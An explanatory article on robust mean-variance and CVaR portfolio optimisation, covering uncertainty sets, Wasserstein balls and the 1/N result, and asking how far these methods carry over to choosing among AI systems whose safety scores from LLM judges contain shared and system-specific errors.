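# Robust mean-variance and CVaR portfolio optimisation, and whether it transfers to choosing among AI systems with noisy safety scores

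## Choosing investments and choosing AI systems from uncertain numbers

Robust portfolio optimisation is a family of methods for dividing money among investments when the investor has only rough estimates of their expected returns, risks or full distribution of outcomes. The investor sets a range of plausible values, rather than relying on a single estimate, and picks the portfolio whose worst result across that range is best. The methods combine the portfolio theory that Harry Markowitz began in 1952 with robust optimisation, which operations researchers developed mostly from the late 1990s on.

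A company that deploys AI faces a similar choice. It has several systems to choose from, usually large language models (LLMs), and a safety score for each, but it has good reason to think the scores are inaccurate. Whether portfolio mathematics can help depends on how closely the two problems match.

### Two assets

Suppose an investor puts a fraction w₁ of a sum into one asset and the rest, w₂ = 1 − w₁, into another. These fractions are the weights. Each asset has an expected return μ, the average over everything it might pay, and a variance σ², the average squared distance from that mean. The covariance σ₁₂ measures how far the two returns move together: it equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, built the theory on two formulas, which for two assets read:

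E = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂

V = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂σ₁₂

The portfolio's expected return E is a weighted average of the assets' expected returns. Its variance V also depends on how those returns are correlated, so mixing assets can reduce risk. Suppose money is split evenly between two assets, each with a standard deviation of 20%. The portfolio's standard deviation is about 14% if their returns are uncorrelated and about 17% if the correlation is 0.5. If the returns are perfectly correlated, it stays at 20% and mixing doesn't reduce risk.

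An investor who considers only expected return should put everything into the asset with the highest one. Markowitz rejected that rule because it never favours diversification, which sensible investors practise. His replacement keeps only "efficient" portfolios, those with the least variance for a given expected return or more, and the most expected return for a given variance or less. The number of holdings is a poor guide to how diversified a portfolio is. Sixty railway shares are less diversified than the same money spread over railways, utilities, mines and factories, because firms in one industry tend to do badly together. Correlation therefore limits how far diversification can reduce risk, which *Markowitz Revisited* (Markowitz, 1976) calls the "law of the average covariance". With any number of assets like the pair above, all correlated at 0.5, the portfolio's standard deviation never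 falls below about 14%.

Variance treats large gains and large losses the same way. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures only the bad outcomes, as the average loss in the worst share of cases, for example the worst 5%. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain it with six equally likely scenarios. Suppose the losses are 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 40. The CVaR for the worst third is the average of the two largest, 25. The older measure, value-at-risk, is the loss at the edge of that worst third, here 4. If the largest loss grew from 40 to 100, value-at-risk would still be 4, but CVaR would rise to 55. That sensitivity is useful to anyone worried about rare disasters, but it can also make CVaR perform relatively poorly on new data when the model of the tail is wrong, as Sarykalin and colleagues warn.

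### What optimisation does to errors

All of this takes the means, variances and covariances as given. Markowitz called estimating them "another story", of which he had read "only the first page of the first chapter".

If three assets have the same true expected return, and an analyst's estimates of it have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 points too high on average. Picking the asset with the highest estimate favours overestimated assets as well as good ones. Because these three are equally good, only the errors determine which one is picked. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that different fields discovered this effect separately and named it the optimizer's curse, error maximisation or overfitting.

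In portfolios it can undo the point of optimising. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, warned that unconstrained mean-variance optimisation can do worse than simply giving every asset the same weight, though he still rated the method above many ad hoc ones. The same thing happens with risk estimates. The textbook chapter *Error Maximization* describes how the optimiser also loads up on assets whose standard deviations and correlations the analyst has underestimated, and adds that bringing in more asset classes usually makes matters worse. (The chapter files "hypersensitive to input errors" under fallacies, so practitioners do not agree on how much damage follows.)

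Robust optimisation replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set, the values that the decision maker treats as possible. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, introduce it with an investor who divides money between risky assets and cash and requires that the portfolio lose nothing for any combination of returns in the set. A bigger set means a lower expected return and a smaller chance of loss. They tested this on ten stock and bond indices with 300 past monthly returns. On the original data, portfolios from an exact probabilistic model did slightly better than the best robust ones. When they randomly changed every return figure by up to 2%, at least one of the robust approaches always beat the exact model. This was a single random trial, though they call the result typical.

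An ambiguity set contains whole probability distributions instead of values, such as every distribution with a given mean and variance, or every distribution within a fixed distance (the radius) of the one estimated from past data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) then picks the decision with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. With a radius of zero, the investor trusts the data completely, and as the radius grows, the investor guards against more ways the estimate could be wrong.

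### Several AI systems, one score each

A buyer can choose among AI models much as an investor chooses among Markowitz's efficient portfolios. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) describes how Microsoft ranks the models in its catalogue by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests from a test called HarmBench that get a harmful answer. A lower rate is safer. A chart plots this rate against each model's quality, so the buyer can take the safest model at a given level of quality or the highest-quality model that meets a safety threshold.

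The buyer can use such scores to pick one system for a job, split the work among several, or reject them all. Buyers usually pick one. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies a company that must assign exactly one model to each kind of work (coding, support tickets, document summaries) within a fixed budget. A traffic split sends fixed fractions of the work to different systems. Databricks, a data and AI platform, lets customers set each model's percentage and requires the percentages to sum to 100, as portfolio weights do, but it offers the feature for gradual roll-outs, A/B tests and load balancing, not as a hedge against harm. The buyer can reject every system if none meets the acceptance threshold, the highest harm rate at which a system may be deployed. A developer choosing among candidate versions of its own model has the same options.

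### What a measured harm rate contains

For system i, write the measured harm rate mᵢ as

mᵢ = hᵢ + s + dᵢ

where hᵢ is the true harm rate, s is the shared error, the same for every system in the comparison, and dᵢ is the system-specific error.

A lenient grader is an everyday cause of shared error. Evaluators often use one LLM as the judge of every system's answers. The makers of *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks mix several mental skills, found that scoring models with a single judge shifted the results by the amount of that judge's leniency unless they corrected for it. On a safety test, a lenient judge would wave through borderline answers from all systems and make all of them look safer. (Leniency was not the whole story in *GIM*: without the correction, changing the judge also reordered the models.)

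Apologies are a common cause of system-specific error. Models differ in how much they apologise, and *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologies sway LLM judges enough to create differences in safety scores where no real difference exists. Error can also arise when the judge and the system are related. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites an analysis in which most of twelve judges favoured their own answers and those of models from the same family.

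The distinction matters because the two errors affect different decisions. Suppose the acceptance threshold is 4%, systems A and B measure 2% and 3%, and a lenient judge has lowered both measurements by 2.5 percentage points. The true rates are 4.5% and 5.5%, so the ranking is right but the buyer should reject both. Shared error cancels when the systems are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with a threshold. Khosravi and Huo prove the result about comparisons for their own problem. They show that adding the same amount to every model's score on one kind of work never changes the assignment, while adding an amount to all of one model's scores can.

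More testing helps with only part of this. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, splits each score into an overall mean, a model effect, a question effect that all models share, and leftover noise. Hard questions lower every model's score, so accounting for them makes comparisons more precise. In data on six models answering 1,497 knowledge questions, this cut the standard error of a difference between two models from 0.0157 to 0.0130. But the model effect combines the model's true quality with any consistent grader bias towards it, and extra questions reduce the noise but not the bias. Khosravi and Huo point out that an evaluator can't distinguish a judge's bias towards one model from that model being better.

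The neat sum is also a simplification. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the exact effect of an imperfect judge on a measured rate. Translated from correct answers to harmful ones, it reads

m = h·q₁ + (1 − h)(1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and q₀ the share of harmless ones it clears. Take a judge that catches 80% and clears 98%. A system with a true harm rate of 1% measures about 2.8%, and one with a true rate of 10% measures 9.8%. The same judge, with the same habits, overstates one system by 1.8 points and understates the other by 0.2. So "shared" error is only roughly shared, and the approximation is best when the systems' true rates lie close together. In this example the order survives. It may not when the judge reads one system's answers more accurately than another's. In a case study with two models,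 Fiedler found that a correction which assumed equal accuracy gave a confident answer with the wrong sign.

### Where the two problems line up

| Portfolio problem | AI problem | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | AI system | Close |
| Expected return | Safety outcome: the true harm rate, lower being better | Close: both are averages |
| Weight | Traffic share | Close for a traffic split; a pick allows only 0 or 1 |
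| Cash | Rejecting every system | Partial: rejection also gives up the service |
| Error in an estimated return | Score error | Loose: the true harm rate may never come to light |

A harm rate is an average over tasks, so it corresponds to expected return, although the leaderboard chart can make it look like variance. Variance in Markowitz's model describes how returns will fluctuate after the purchase, whereas a score error stays fixed. If the test understated a system's harm rate by two points, the rate is two points higher than the buyer thinks for as long as the system and its work stay the same. The closest financial counterpart to this error is the investor's ignorance of the expected returns μ, which Markowitz set aside and robust methods account for.

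Markowitz's variance formula still applies, with score errors in place of returns. Suppose the shared error and each system-specific error are independent and have a standard deviation of one point. If the buyer relies on one system, the uncertainty in the harm rate is about 1.41 points. Splitting tasks evenly between two systems reduces it to 1.22, but adding more systems can't bring it below 1, because they all have the shared error. Splitting also raises the expected harm with every task it sends to the system with the higher harm rate.

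A buyer who picks a single system gets no benefit from diversification, because setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 removes the covariance term from the formula.

The unobserved harm rate is the more serious gap. An investor sees what each asset returned and can check how far last year's forecasts missed, but an operator sees only the harms that users report or monitors catch. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that many safety measures are proxies. Nobody tests for biological risk by carrying out an attack, so evaluators measure things like whether a model gives relevant information or shortens planning. Microsoft warns that the benchmarks on its own leaderboards can overestimate or underestimate real-world safety. It sends HarmBench's requests without attack techniques and with its content filters off, conditions that few deployed systems will match.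 Without a record of past errors, the operator has little basis for choosing a radius.

### Three tests of transfer

Portfolio formulas may not fit the choice among AI systems. A theorem about weights that can take any value between 0 and 1 may be uninformative when the buyer must pick one system, and a rule for ranking assets doesn't necessarily determine when to reject them all.

A robust guarantee covers only the values or distributions inside the assumed set, so it depends on whether the errors fit that set. If every judge in use is lenient, a small set centred on the measured harm rates can miss all the true ones. A set designed for independent errors has the wrong shape when most of the error is shared. Only measurements of real safety scores can show whether the errors fit the assumed sets.

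A robust method's caution may not improve decisions. The method can pick the same system as the plain ranking after more work, or reject a system that was fine. It should be judged by regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one would have been.

Khosravi and Huo devised an exact check of whether score errors could change a company's choice of models. It solves the problem once with the estimated scores, then again with the plausible scores least favourable to the first answer, and tests whether that answer is still optimal. With errors as large as those they measured on real data, the check settled only 1 case in 210, so it gave a buyer little to act on.

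## Theorems on mean-variance choice with uncertain inputs

Robust versions of Markowitz's problem are usually equivalent to the ordinary problem plus a penalty that depends on the weights. The shape of the uncertainty set determines which allocations have a large penalty, and its radius determines how large the penalty is. The penalty can change the decision only if it varies between allocations, so this is the main thing to check when applying the formulas to AI systems.

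### A ball around the estimated means

Suppose an investor has estimates μ̂ of the expected returns of several assets and thinks the true values μ lie within a distance r of them. Write u = μ − μ̂ for the error, and w'μ for the weighted sum w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …. The portfolio's expected return is then

w'μ = w'μ̂ + w'u

Only w'u is uncertain, so the worst case is the error of length at most r that makes w'u as low as possible. If distance means ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a floor: w'u can't fall below −‖w‖₂‖u‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …). The error u = −r·w/‖w‖₂ has length r and reaches that floor. Hence

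worst-case return = w'μ̂ − r‖w‖₂

The worst error is proportional to the weights, so it is largest for the assets the investor holds most of. ‖w‖₂ is 1 for a portfolio with everything in one asset, 0.71 for an even split between two assets, and 0.1 for an even split among a hundred, so this penalty favours spreading the money.

Hölder's inequality gives the same result for other measures of distance, with the dual norm in place of ‖w‖₂. If the ball limits the largest single error, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. If the ball limits the sum of the absolute errors, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, ‖w‖∞.

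These variants can lead to different decisions. If an investor can't bet against assets ("short" them), the portfolio weights are non-negative and add up to one, so ‖w‖₁ is always 1. *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the robust adjustment is then the same for every allocation. An investor who fears that every estimate is too high by up to r therefore ends up with the same portfolio as one who trusts the estimates completely. With shorting allowed, ‖w‖₁ equals 1 plus twice the total short position, so the penalty increases with the amount shorted.

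### Boxes and ellipsoids

A box gives each estimate its own margin of error γᵢ. The worst case lowers every estimate held in positive amounts by its full margin:

worst-case return = w'μ̂ − (γ₁|w₁| + γ₂|w₂| + …)

For an investor who doesn't short, this amounts to subtracting γᵢ from each estimate and then optimising as usual. The box is pessimistic because it allows every estimate to be wrong in the bad direction at once. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a set with a budget. Each return can drop to its lower limit, but the drops, measured as fractions of the full drop, can total at most Γ. With Γ = 2, two returns can fall to their lower limits, or four can fall halfway. In their test on ten indices, this set gave conservative portfolios on the original data, but the portfolios' performance hardly changed when the data moved by up to 5%.

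An ellipsoid also takes account of how the errors are correlated. Let Ω be the covariance matrix of the estimation errors, and let the set contain every μ with

(μ − μ̂)'Ω⁻¹(μ − μ̂) ≤ κ²

To find the worst case, factor the matrix as Ω = LL' and write the error as u = Lz. The condition becomes ‖z‖₂ ≤ κ, which is a plain ball, and w'u becomes (L'w)'z. The ball result then applies with L'w in place of w. Since ‖L'w‖₂ = √(w'LL'w) = √(w'Ωw),

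worst-case return = w'μ̂ − κ√(w'Ωw)

The square root is the standard error of the portfolio's estimated return, so the investor subtracts κ standard errors. *Robust optimization*, a chapter in the portfolio manual of the optimisation-software company MOSEK, uses the same penalty and notes that setting its multiplier to zero gives the ordinary problem.

If the estimates are averages of n independent past returns with covariance Σ, then Ω = Σ/n, and the penalty is κ/√n times the portfolio's standard deviation. The robust investor then picks a portfolio from Markowitz's efficient set, just as a more risk-averse investor would. An ellipsoid can lead to a portfolio outside that set only when Ω is not proportional to Σ.

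Score errors do have a different pattern. For a traffic split, where lower harm is better, the worst-case harm rate is the measured rate plus κ√(w'Ωw). Suppose the shared error has variance τ² and each system-specific error has variance ωᵢ², all independent. Because the traffic shares add up to one,

w'Ωw = τ² + ω₁²w₁² + ω₂²w₂² + …

The shared part is the same for every split. When τ² is much larger than the rest, the whole penalty is nearly constant, so it raises the worst-case harm rate without doing much to the shares. A round ball of similar size would move the shares towards equality, as if the systems' errors had nothing in common. (When the buyer can pick only one system, ‖w‖ is 1 for every pick and a round ball has no effect on which one wins.)

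### Sets built from a regression

So far the investor has simply had the margins to hand. Iyengar and Goldfarb, in *Robust Portfolio Selection*, lecture slides on the approach they published as *Robust portfolio selection problems* (2003), get them from a regression. Their model explains each asset's return by a mean, a set of market-wide factors and a leftover:

return = μ + V'f + ε

Here f is the vector of factor returns and V is the matrix of loadings, which measure how strongly each asset responds to each factor. Regressing an asset's past returns on the factors gives estimates of its mean and loadings, and the F-distribution gives a confidence region around them at the level ω the investor picks. The region for the means is a box, and γᵢ is half the width of the usual confidence interval for a regression intercept. The region for each asset's loadings is an ellipsoid with radius ρᵢ.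 The residual variances are bounded by intervals, which take some extra resampling of the data to estimate.

The worst-case mean follows from the box formula. The errors in the loadings can all line up, so their combined error can lie anywhere in a ball of radius ρ₁|w₁| + ρ₂|w₂| + …, and the worst-case variance uses the largest factor variance in that ball. With confidence ω for each asset, the box holds all N true means with probability ω^N. For ten assets at 95% confidence each, that probability is about 60%. Iyengar and Goldfarb's simulations had 500 assets, so 95% joint confidence would require about 99.99% for each asset.

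Computers can easily solve all of these problems as second-order cone programs, which have a linear objective and can require that the Euclidean length of one linear expression be no more than another linear expression. The ellipsoid penalty fits this form if we add a variable s, require ‖L'w‖₂ ≤ s, and maximise w'μ̂ − κs. The solver then makes s as small as the constraint allows, which is √(w'Ωw). *A warmstarting technique for general conic optimization in interior point methods* (2025) enters the ordinary variance term in the same way, using the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix.

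The worst-case factor variance is harder to handle because the constraint on it must hold for infinitely many possible loadings. The S-procedure, a result from control theory, replaces these conditions with a single matrix inequality, and diagonalising the matrix leaves a short list of cone constraints. Iyengar and Goldfarb found that the worst-case solving effort is comparable to that of a quadratic program, which is what Markowitz's original problem is. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, had laid the general foundation for ellipsoidal sets of this kind. Robust models can be much faster to solve than exact probabilistic ones. Bertsimas and colleagues solved 600 robust problems in a little under ten minutes on a laptop, while eight exact versions took 5.2 hours.

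### A ball of distributions

Blanchet, Chen and Zhou (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Wasserstein Distances*, guard against errors in the whole return distribution rather than only in its means and loadings. They start from the empirical distribution, which gives each of n past return vectors a probability of 1/n. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution that can be made from it by moving probability mass an average squared distance of at most δ, so √δ is in the same units as returns.

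Their Proposition 1 gives the worst-case mean:

lowest expected return = w'μ̂ − √δ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the dual of the norm that measures the moves. They prove it by duality, but a direct argument also works. Moving an observation by a vector Δ changes the portfolio's return by w'Δ, which is at worst −‖w‖ times the length of Δ. The average length of the moves can't be more than √δ, because an average is never larger than the root of the average square. Shifting every observation by the same vector, in the worst direction, reaches the limit. So for the mean, a Wasserstein ball does exactly what a norm ball of radius r = √δ does.

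Theorem 1 deals with the variance. Writing Σ̂ for the covariance matrix of the past data, the largest variance in the ball is

(√(w'Σ̂w) + √δ‖w‖)²

This also follows directly from the fact that the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, so the moves can add at most √δ‖w‖ to the standard deviation. They reach that limit if they push each outcome further from the mean in proportion to its distance from it. The full problem is to minimise this expression over weights that add up to one, while keeping the worst-case mean at or above a target.

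The worst distribution for the mean shifts all the data one way, while the worst distribution for the variance stretches the data and leaves the mean unchanged. Blanchet and colleagues let each have the full budget δ. The investor therefore guards against two worst cases that no single distribution in the ball can produce together, which makes the method somewhat more cautious than one that guards against each distribution in the ball separately.

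### Robustness as regularisation

Statisticians often use regularisation, which penalises large coefficients so that a fitted model follows the noise less closely. Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients and the lasso penalises absolute ones. The formulas above have the same structure, with weights in place of coefficients. Portfolio managers had been adding such penalties for years because they seemed to help, and Blanchet and colleagues offer their theorem as a theoretical justification for doing so.

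Because the two formulations are equivalent, an investor who penalises ‖w‖ is already protecting against the distributions in a Wasserstein ball. Switching to the robust formulation gives no better portfolio than tuning the penalty would, but it lets the investor interpret the penalty's strength as the size of the error they want to withstand.

Hu (2026), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, gives a much shorter proof and shows where the equivalence stops holding. Variance isn't linear in the probabilities because it contains the square of a mean. Hu therefore writes the variance as the minimum, over all numbers t, of the expected value of (w'R − t)², where R is the vector of returns. The minimum occurs when t is the mean of w'R. For any fixed t, the expected value is linear in the probabilities, so standard duality applies.

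Hu then applies the method to an investor who minimises variance minus λ times expected return, all in one objective. The robust version is to minimise, over w and t,

avg[(w'Rᵢ − t)² − λw'Rᵢ] + √δ‖w‖·√(avg[(2(w'Rᵢ − t) − λ)²]) + δ‖w‖²

where avg is the average over the past returns. With λ = 0 this reduces to Blanchet and colleagues' formula. With λ above zero, the middle term multiplies ‖w‖ by a quantity that itself depends on the portfolio's returns, so it is no longer a simple penalty on the weights. Hu calls the link to regularisation "more subtle" here. The reason is that one distribution now has to do both kinds of damage, and any budget spent on lowering the mean isn't available for raising the variance.

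Hu also covers ambiguity sets based on divergences, which compare probabilities instead of distances moved. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst-case variance becomes

the smallest value, over t and α > 0, of α·ln(E[exp((w'R − t)²/α)]) + αδ

where E is the average under the central estimate. A Kullback–Leibler ball around past data only reweights returns that have already happened. It can make a crash in the record more likely, but it can't include a crash worse than any on record, as a Wasserstein ball can. For a safety test, the counterpart is the difference between finding that known failures are more common than the test suggested and finding a new kind of failure.

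### Getting the radius from the data

The robust portfolio depends on the radius of the uncertainty set. *Portfolio Selection by Joint Estimation-Robustness Optimization with the Return and Risk Constraints* (2026) repeats a common criticism, that the investor has to fix the size of this set before the problem is well defined, and that a badly sized set often gives a portfolio that is too conservative. In the paper's method, the investor instead specifies an acceptable return and risk, and the optimisation finds the portfolio that stays acceptable over the largest possible set. For a norm ball and a minimum return *a*, this means maximising (w'μ̂ − a)/‖w‖.

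Blanchet and colleagues keep the radius δ but choose it from the data. Sampling error changes the value of the best portfolio by an amount of order 1/√n. The penalty is proportional to √δ, so δ should be of order 1/n for the two to match. The penalty then halves with four times as much data. If δ shrinks faster than 1/n, the protection becomes negligible.

They choose the smallest δ for which, with, say, 95% confidence, the truly optimal portfolio is optimal under at least one distribution in the ball. They also lower the investor's return target by a matching amount, because keeping the original target would make the portfolio too aggressive.

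This is a much weaker requirement than having the ball contain the true distribution. The radius needed for that grows quickly with the number of assets, which is why Blanchet and colleagues object to an earlier rule. They need the ball to be right only about the decision. That principle is also good for AI scores, since a buyer can choose correctly without knowing everything about a system's behaviour.

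It is less clear how much the refinement helps. In simulations in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025), results were fairly stable for moderate radii near the one calculated from data, and got worse only when the radius was too large. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trained models to predict both the centre and the radius of the ball. Coverage was reliable in controlled settings, but decisions weren't consistently better.

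### Two assets as the radius grows

In a two-asset example, asset A has an estimated return of 10% and asset B has 4%. Both have a standard deviation of 20%, their returns are uncorrelated, and shorting isn't allowed. The investor maximises the worst-case return minus the variance. The table gives the percentage invested in A for three uncertainty sets: a ball of radius r, a square box that allows each estimate an error of up to r, and an ellipse with half-width r for B and 2r for A, whose estimate is less reliable.

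| r (percentage points) | Round ball | Square box | Ellipse, wider for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 1 | 82.7 | 87.5 | 76.1 |
| 2 | 78.7 | 87.5 | 66.3 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 87.5 | 47.7 |
| 10 | 63.9 | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| 20 | 58.4 | 87.5 | 28.6 |
| No limit | 50 | 87.5 | 20 |

The investor's data and preferences are the same in all three columns. At a radius of five points, the share in A ranges from 48% to 88%, depending only on the shape of the set.

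A radius of five points is modest. With ten years of independent returns, the standard error of each mean is 20%/√10, or 6.3 points. A round ball that contains both true means with 95% probability needs a radius of about 15.5 points, and the investor would then put about 60% in A. At that radius, the estimates have lost most of their influence on the allocation, even though A looks two and a half times as good as the other asset.

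The investor can now also hold cash that pays nothing. Once the ball's radius exceeds 10.8 points, which is √(10² + 4²), it includes the possibility that both expected returns are zero. Any investment then has a worst-case expected return of zero or less and some variance, so the investor holds only cash. The 95% ball's radius is well above 10.8 points.

### Why extreme ambiguity leads to equal weights

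The 50% at the bottom of the round-ball column is an instance of a general theorem. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, show that for many measures of risk, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of radius κ is

risk under the central estimate + Cκ‖w‖

where C depends only on the risk measure. (Their κ is a distance, so it corresponds to √δ.) For a risk measure equal to the expected loss plus γ standard deviations, C is √(1 + γ²). Among weights that add up to one, equal weights have the smallest norm. Any other portfolio may have a lower estimated risk, but that advantage is fixed, while its extra penalty grows in proportion to κ. At some radius the equal-weight portfolio overtakes it.

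The norm determines whether the optimal weights ever become exactly equal. When the penalty is on the largest weight, moving away from equal weights raises the penalty in proportion to the size of the move, so the weights become equal at a finite radius. With the Euclidean norm, a small move of size ε raises the penalty only by something of order ε², so the weights approach equality as the radius grows but never reach it. Pflug and colleagues checked both cases on 151 weekly returns of seven indices, covering shares, bonds, gold and property. With the penalty on the largest weight and CVaR as the risk measure, the weights became equal at a radius of 0.026, well below the 0.073 at which the theorem guarantees equality.

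They don't recommend equal weights in general, but they think the result explains why such a crude rule does well in comparisons: the models it competes with are probably not accurate enough for optimisation. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, reaches the same portfolio more simply, by proving that equal weights are optimal for anyone whose beliefs would stay the same if the assets swapped names. A very large round ball has much the same effect as those beliefs, because it swamps any differences between the assets in the data.

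The theorem also holds less generally than its title suggests. Carassus and Wiesel (2023), in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization*, show that as ambiguity grows, the investor approaches the allowed portfolio with the smallest norm. That portfolio is an even spread if the investor must hold some minimum amount of risky assets, but it contains no risky assets if that is allowed, as in the cash example. Uneven errors also change the limit, which is why the ellipse column ends at 20% and not at 50%.

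Which part of the distribution is uncertain also matters. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, consider an investor who knows each asset's distribution well but not how the assets move together. As uncertainty about how they move together grows, concentrating the money becomes optimal, because in the worst case all the assets fall at once and spreading the money gives no protection.

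For AI systems, then, what a very cautious buyer should do depends mainly on whether they can reject every system, and little on the scores. If they have to use some mixture and assume a large, round uncertainty set around the scores, they should split the traffic evenly, including to the system that scored worst. They should reject every system if that is allowed and they count rejection as zero exposure.

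### What the guarantees assume

| Result | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Iyengar and Goldfarb's box | It contains all N true means with probability ω^N | Independent, normally distributed returns that follow the factor model, with leftovers unrelated across assets |
| Blanchet and colleagues' radius | In large samples, the truly optimal portfolio is optimal for some distribution in the ball, with the chosen confidence | A stable return process that obeys a central limit theorem and has finite fourth moments; a single optimal portfolio |
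| A radius that covers the whole distribution, fixed in advance | The ball contains the true distribution with high probability | Light tails, meaning that extreme returns are very rare |
| Hu's convergence theorem | The estimated optimum approaches the true one at a rate of 1/√n | Independent draws, with finite fourth moments |
| Pflug and colleagues' limit | The weights approach equality as the radius grows | Almost nothing: it is a property of the formula when weights add up to one |

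Heavy tails are a familiar worry in finance, and Hu's experiments illustrate that the usual normal approximation can fail when fourth moments don't exist. Heavy tails are less of a problem for harm rates because each task either ends in harm or doesn't, so all the moments are finite.

The statistical guarantees all share an assumption that matters more for AI. They treat the data as accurate observations of what the investor cares about, so the only error comes from having too few observations. This is reasonable for past returns, because the price record shows what an investor would have earned. A safety score also depends on a grader, which can make mistakes. A measured harm rate of 3% has a standard error of about 0.54 percentage points on a test of 1,000 tasks, and about 0.05 on 100,000. If the radius of the uncertainty set follows the 1/√n rule, it shrinks at the same rate. The error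 from a lenient grader doesn't shrink, so as tasks are added the set narrows around a harm rate that is too low.

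## Theorems on worst-case CVaR

An investor who fears rare disasters can minimise CVaR instead of variance, and can guard against estimation errors with the same kinds of uncertainty set. Most of the resulting theorems again reduce the robust problem to an ordinary one plus a penalty. They are less useful for harm scores, because the CVaR of a yes-or-no outcome is just the harm rate rescaled.

### Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula

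Computing CVaR from its definition takes two steps: find the value-at-risk, then average the losses beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, replaced both steps with one minimisation. For a loss L and a confidence level β, which is 95% when the concern is the worst 5% of cases,

CVaR = the smallest value, over t, of t + E[(L − t)₊]/(1 − β)

Here (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't.

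For the same six equally likely losses, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 40, with the worst third as the tail, the expression is t plus half the sum of the excesses over t. It equals 30 at t = 0 and 25.5 at t = 3. It falls to 4 + (6 + 36)/2 = 25 at t = 4, stays there until t = 10, and rises back to 30 by t = 20. The minimum, 25, is the CVaR. The lowest t that reaches it, 4, is the value-at-risk.

The advantage is that an investor can search over t and the portfolio weights at the same time. With q past return vectors yₖ, the problem is to minimise

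t + (u₁ + … + u_q)/(q(1 − β))

where each uₖ is at least zero and at least −w'yₖ − t, the portfolio's loss in case k beyond t. This is a linear program, which computers solve easily. Value-at-risk, by contrast, can have many local minima when the investor calculates it from scenarios. Rockafellar and Uryasev first assumed a continuous loss distribution. Lotfi and Zenios (2016), in *Equivalence of robust VaR and CVaR optimization*, note that the two later extended the theory to all distributions, which matters for harm scores because they take only a few values.

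For any fixed t, the expression is linear in the probabilities, as variance was after Hu's rewriting. A robust method can therefore find the worst distribution for each t and then minimise over t.

### Several rival forecasts

Zhu and Fukushima's 2009 model assumes an investor has several candidate distributions and cannot tell which is right. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of the candidates, as Cai, Mao and Song (2026) explain in *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management*. For a fixed t, the worst mixture is the single candidate with the largest expected excess. The investor therefore chooses the portfolio weights and one shared t to minimise the largest of the candidates' CVaR expressions. This is still a linear program if each candidate is a list of scenarios.

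Allowing mixtures matters because a mixture can have a higher CVaR than any of its parts. Suppose one forecaster predicts a loss of exactly 10, and another predicts a 2% chance of losing 20 and no loss otherwise. Their 95% CVaRs are 10 and 8. If the investor gives the forecasters equal weight, the worst 5% of cases consists of a 1% chance of losing 20 and a 4% chance of losing 10, so the CVaR is 12. The worst mixture, with about 97% of the weight on the second forecaster, has a CVaR of 13.9.

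Zhu and Fukushima also let the probabilities of a fixed list of scenarios vary within a box or an ellipsoid, but losses outside the list still have zero probability. In *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity*, Shyamalkumar and Wang (2026) consider an insurer that knows some parts of a mixture well but is unsure of the other parts and of all the weights. Finding the worst case is then no longer a concave problem, so an algorithm can stop at a distribution that is only locally the worst.

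One pessimistic forecast can dominate worst-case CVaR. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Selection under Distributional Uncertainty*, use regret instead. For each forecast, they subtract the lowest CVaR any allowed portfolio could achieve from the chosen portfolio's CVaR, and they pick the portfolio whose largest gap is smallest. This takes one linear program per forecast and one more at the end. If a forecast adds the same amount to every portfolio's CVaR, that amount cancels in the subtraction. An AI buyer could treat each judge as a separate forecast. A judge that was equally harsh on every system could then determine the worst-case CVaR, but its harshness would not affect the regret.

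### When only the mean and standard deviation are known

Suppose the investor knows the mean m and standard deviation s of the loss and nothing else about its distribution. Then

worst-case CVaR = m + s√(β/(1 − β))

*Robust portfolio choice with CVaR and VaR* (Paç and Pınar, 2013) derives this from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For a fixed t, the largest possible expected excess over t is ½[m − t + √(s² + (m − t)²)]. The result follows from substituting this expression into the formula, setting the derivative with respect to t to zero, and simplifying.

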